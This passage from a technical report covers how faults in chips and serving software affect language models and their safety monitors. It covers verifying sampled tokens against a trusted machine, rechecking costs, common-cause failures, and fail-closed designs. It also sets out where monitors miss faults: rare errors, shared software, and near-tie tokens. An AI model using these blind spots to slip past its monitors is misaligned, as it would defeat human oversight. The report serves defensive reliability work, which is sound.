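If two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.9, and the random numbers for this position are 0.1 and 0.3, then at temperature 1 each score is added to its random number, giving totals of 5.1 and 5.2. The trusted machine picks the second token because its total is higher. If the server picked the first, the gap between the two totals is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the server picked a token with a total of 1.2, the gap would be 4.0. On healthy systems, more than 98 per cent of the server's tokens match the trusted machine's exactly.

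Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on deliberate deviations from the correct set-up, allowing false alarms in at most 1 per cent of checks. For two models with eight billion weights, reliable detection took the following number of tokens:

| Deviation | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100 to 500 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Stored intermediate values rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
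| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | up to a few thousand |

The method was less reliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, when the healthy range came from several types of GPU. In that case it missed both the small temperature change and a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. Using the same type of GPU and software for the check restored good results for the temperature change. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped.

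A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit weights with only two tokens, but it would miss errors in how the server picks tokens from the scores because it doesn't check that step.

None of these experiments used a faulty chip. The deviations were permanent or at least frequent, so the results apply best to a fault such as a corrupted weight that stays in memory. If a copy gives one 500-token answer per second and the operator rechecks 1 per cent of its answers, the check accumulates 5,000 tokens in about 17 minutes. That is enough to find a corrupted weight that changes the output as much as 8-bit rounding does. The operator has to keep separate results for each copy, because an average over the fleet would hide a fault in one copy. With 1,000 copies, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means about ten false alarms per round, so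 each alarm needs a second check.

A rare fault is much harder to find. If a chip corrupts one answer in 100,000, the same operator would, on average, recheck the first corrupted answer only after ten million answers, or 116 days. Even then, one badly wrong token among 5,000 would hardly change the average. An error that produces a token almost as likely as the correct one looks like a rounding difference, and an error that changes no token doesn't show in the text.

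The trusted machine also needs its own verified copy of the weights. If the server and the checker load the same damaged file, both will produce the same wrong answer. A mismatch doesn't identify the cause. When Lei and colleagues ran exact comparisons during training, one mismatch came from a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

A model can read a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can generate one, so rechecking 1 per cent of answers would add only about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to the computing. But the result of the check arrives after the user has received the answer or an agent has acted on it.

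### When a fault affects the monitor

A fault can also make a monitor miss something, raise a false alarm or stop working. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens to the monitors of a deployed language model, or whether it happens less often to monitors on separate chips. The case for separate hardware therefore rests on general reliability engineering.

Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of harmful answers, and on one server in 1,000 a fault makes it miss all of them. The average miss rate rises only from 5 to about 5.1 per cent. Sharing hardware with the model matters more when the fault also causes the harmful answers. A monitor on a separate chip would still catch 95 per cent of them. If the same fault disabled the monitor, the monitor would catch none, and 20 times as many would get through. This is a worst case, since a fault that damages the model may leave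 the monitor working. But common-cause failures accounted for most of the remaining risk in the paired shutdown channels described earlier.

Some monitors are easier than others to run on separate hardware from the model. A reviewer that reads only text can run on another server, although this adds a delay if each answer has to wait for approval. A probe needs activations from the model's chip. Engineers could send these to a second chip, at about 8 kilobytes per token for a layer with 4,096 values. This would protect the probe's arithmetic from faults on the model's chip, but those faults could still corrupt the activations before they are sent.

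If a model reviews its own answers using the same loaded copy of its weights, a corrupted weight affects both the answer and the review. Loading a second copy for the review protects against a bit that flips in memory, but not against damage to the file both copies are loaded from. Using a separate chip doesn't protect against faults in shared software. A reviewer running the same faulty compiled code as Claude Haiku 3.5 could have had the same problem on any TPU. Since the documented failures at Anthropic came from software and configuration, running the monitor on different software might prevent more failures than moving it to another chip, though engineers would have to maintain both sets of serving software.

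Belle II, a particle detector in Japan, uses a small neural network in hardware to help decide which collisions to record. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 1.4 million bit flips in this system. Some faults can cause a deadlock, in which parts of the circuit wait for each other forever. The existing monitors could observe a deadlock only inside the circuit's main accelerator. Failures elsewhere showed up only as damaged data packets or timeouts.

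The study proposes adding a monitor at the system's output, which would cover the gap but react more slowly. The monitors could run on separate circuits alongside the network without delaying it, and a reset would usually restore the system after a deadlock. This supports using separate hardware to detect stalled systems. The study didn't test faults in the monitor itself, and its failure categories don't include answers that are wrong but plausible.

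Engineers can also make a monitor's own failures less dangerous. A serving program can hold back each answer until the monitor replies, so that a crashed monitor blocks answers instead of letting them through. It can also treat an invalid or missing score as an alarm. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) presents a structured argument for protecting image classifiers against soft errors by restricting their internal values to expected ranges. One hazard it covers is a driving system mistaking a person for background. A similar argument could form part of the safety case for a neural-network monitor, although range limits miss many of the errors that defective logic circuits produce.

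Regular tests with known harmful and harmless examples can reveal a lasting fault in the monitor. If a fault made the monitor miss half of all harmful answers at random, it would flag all ten harmful examples in a test only about once in 1,000 tests. The examples have to go through every copy of the monitor. Even then, the tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million answers.
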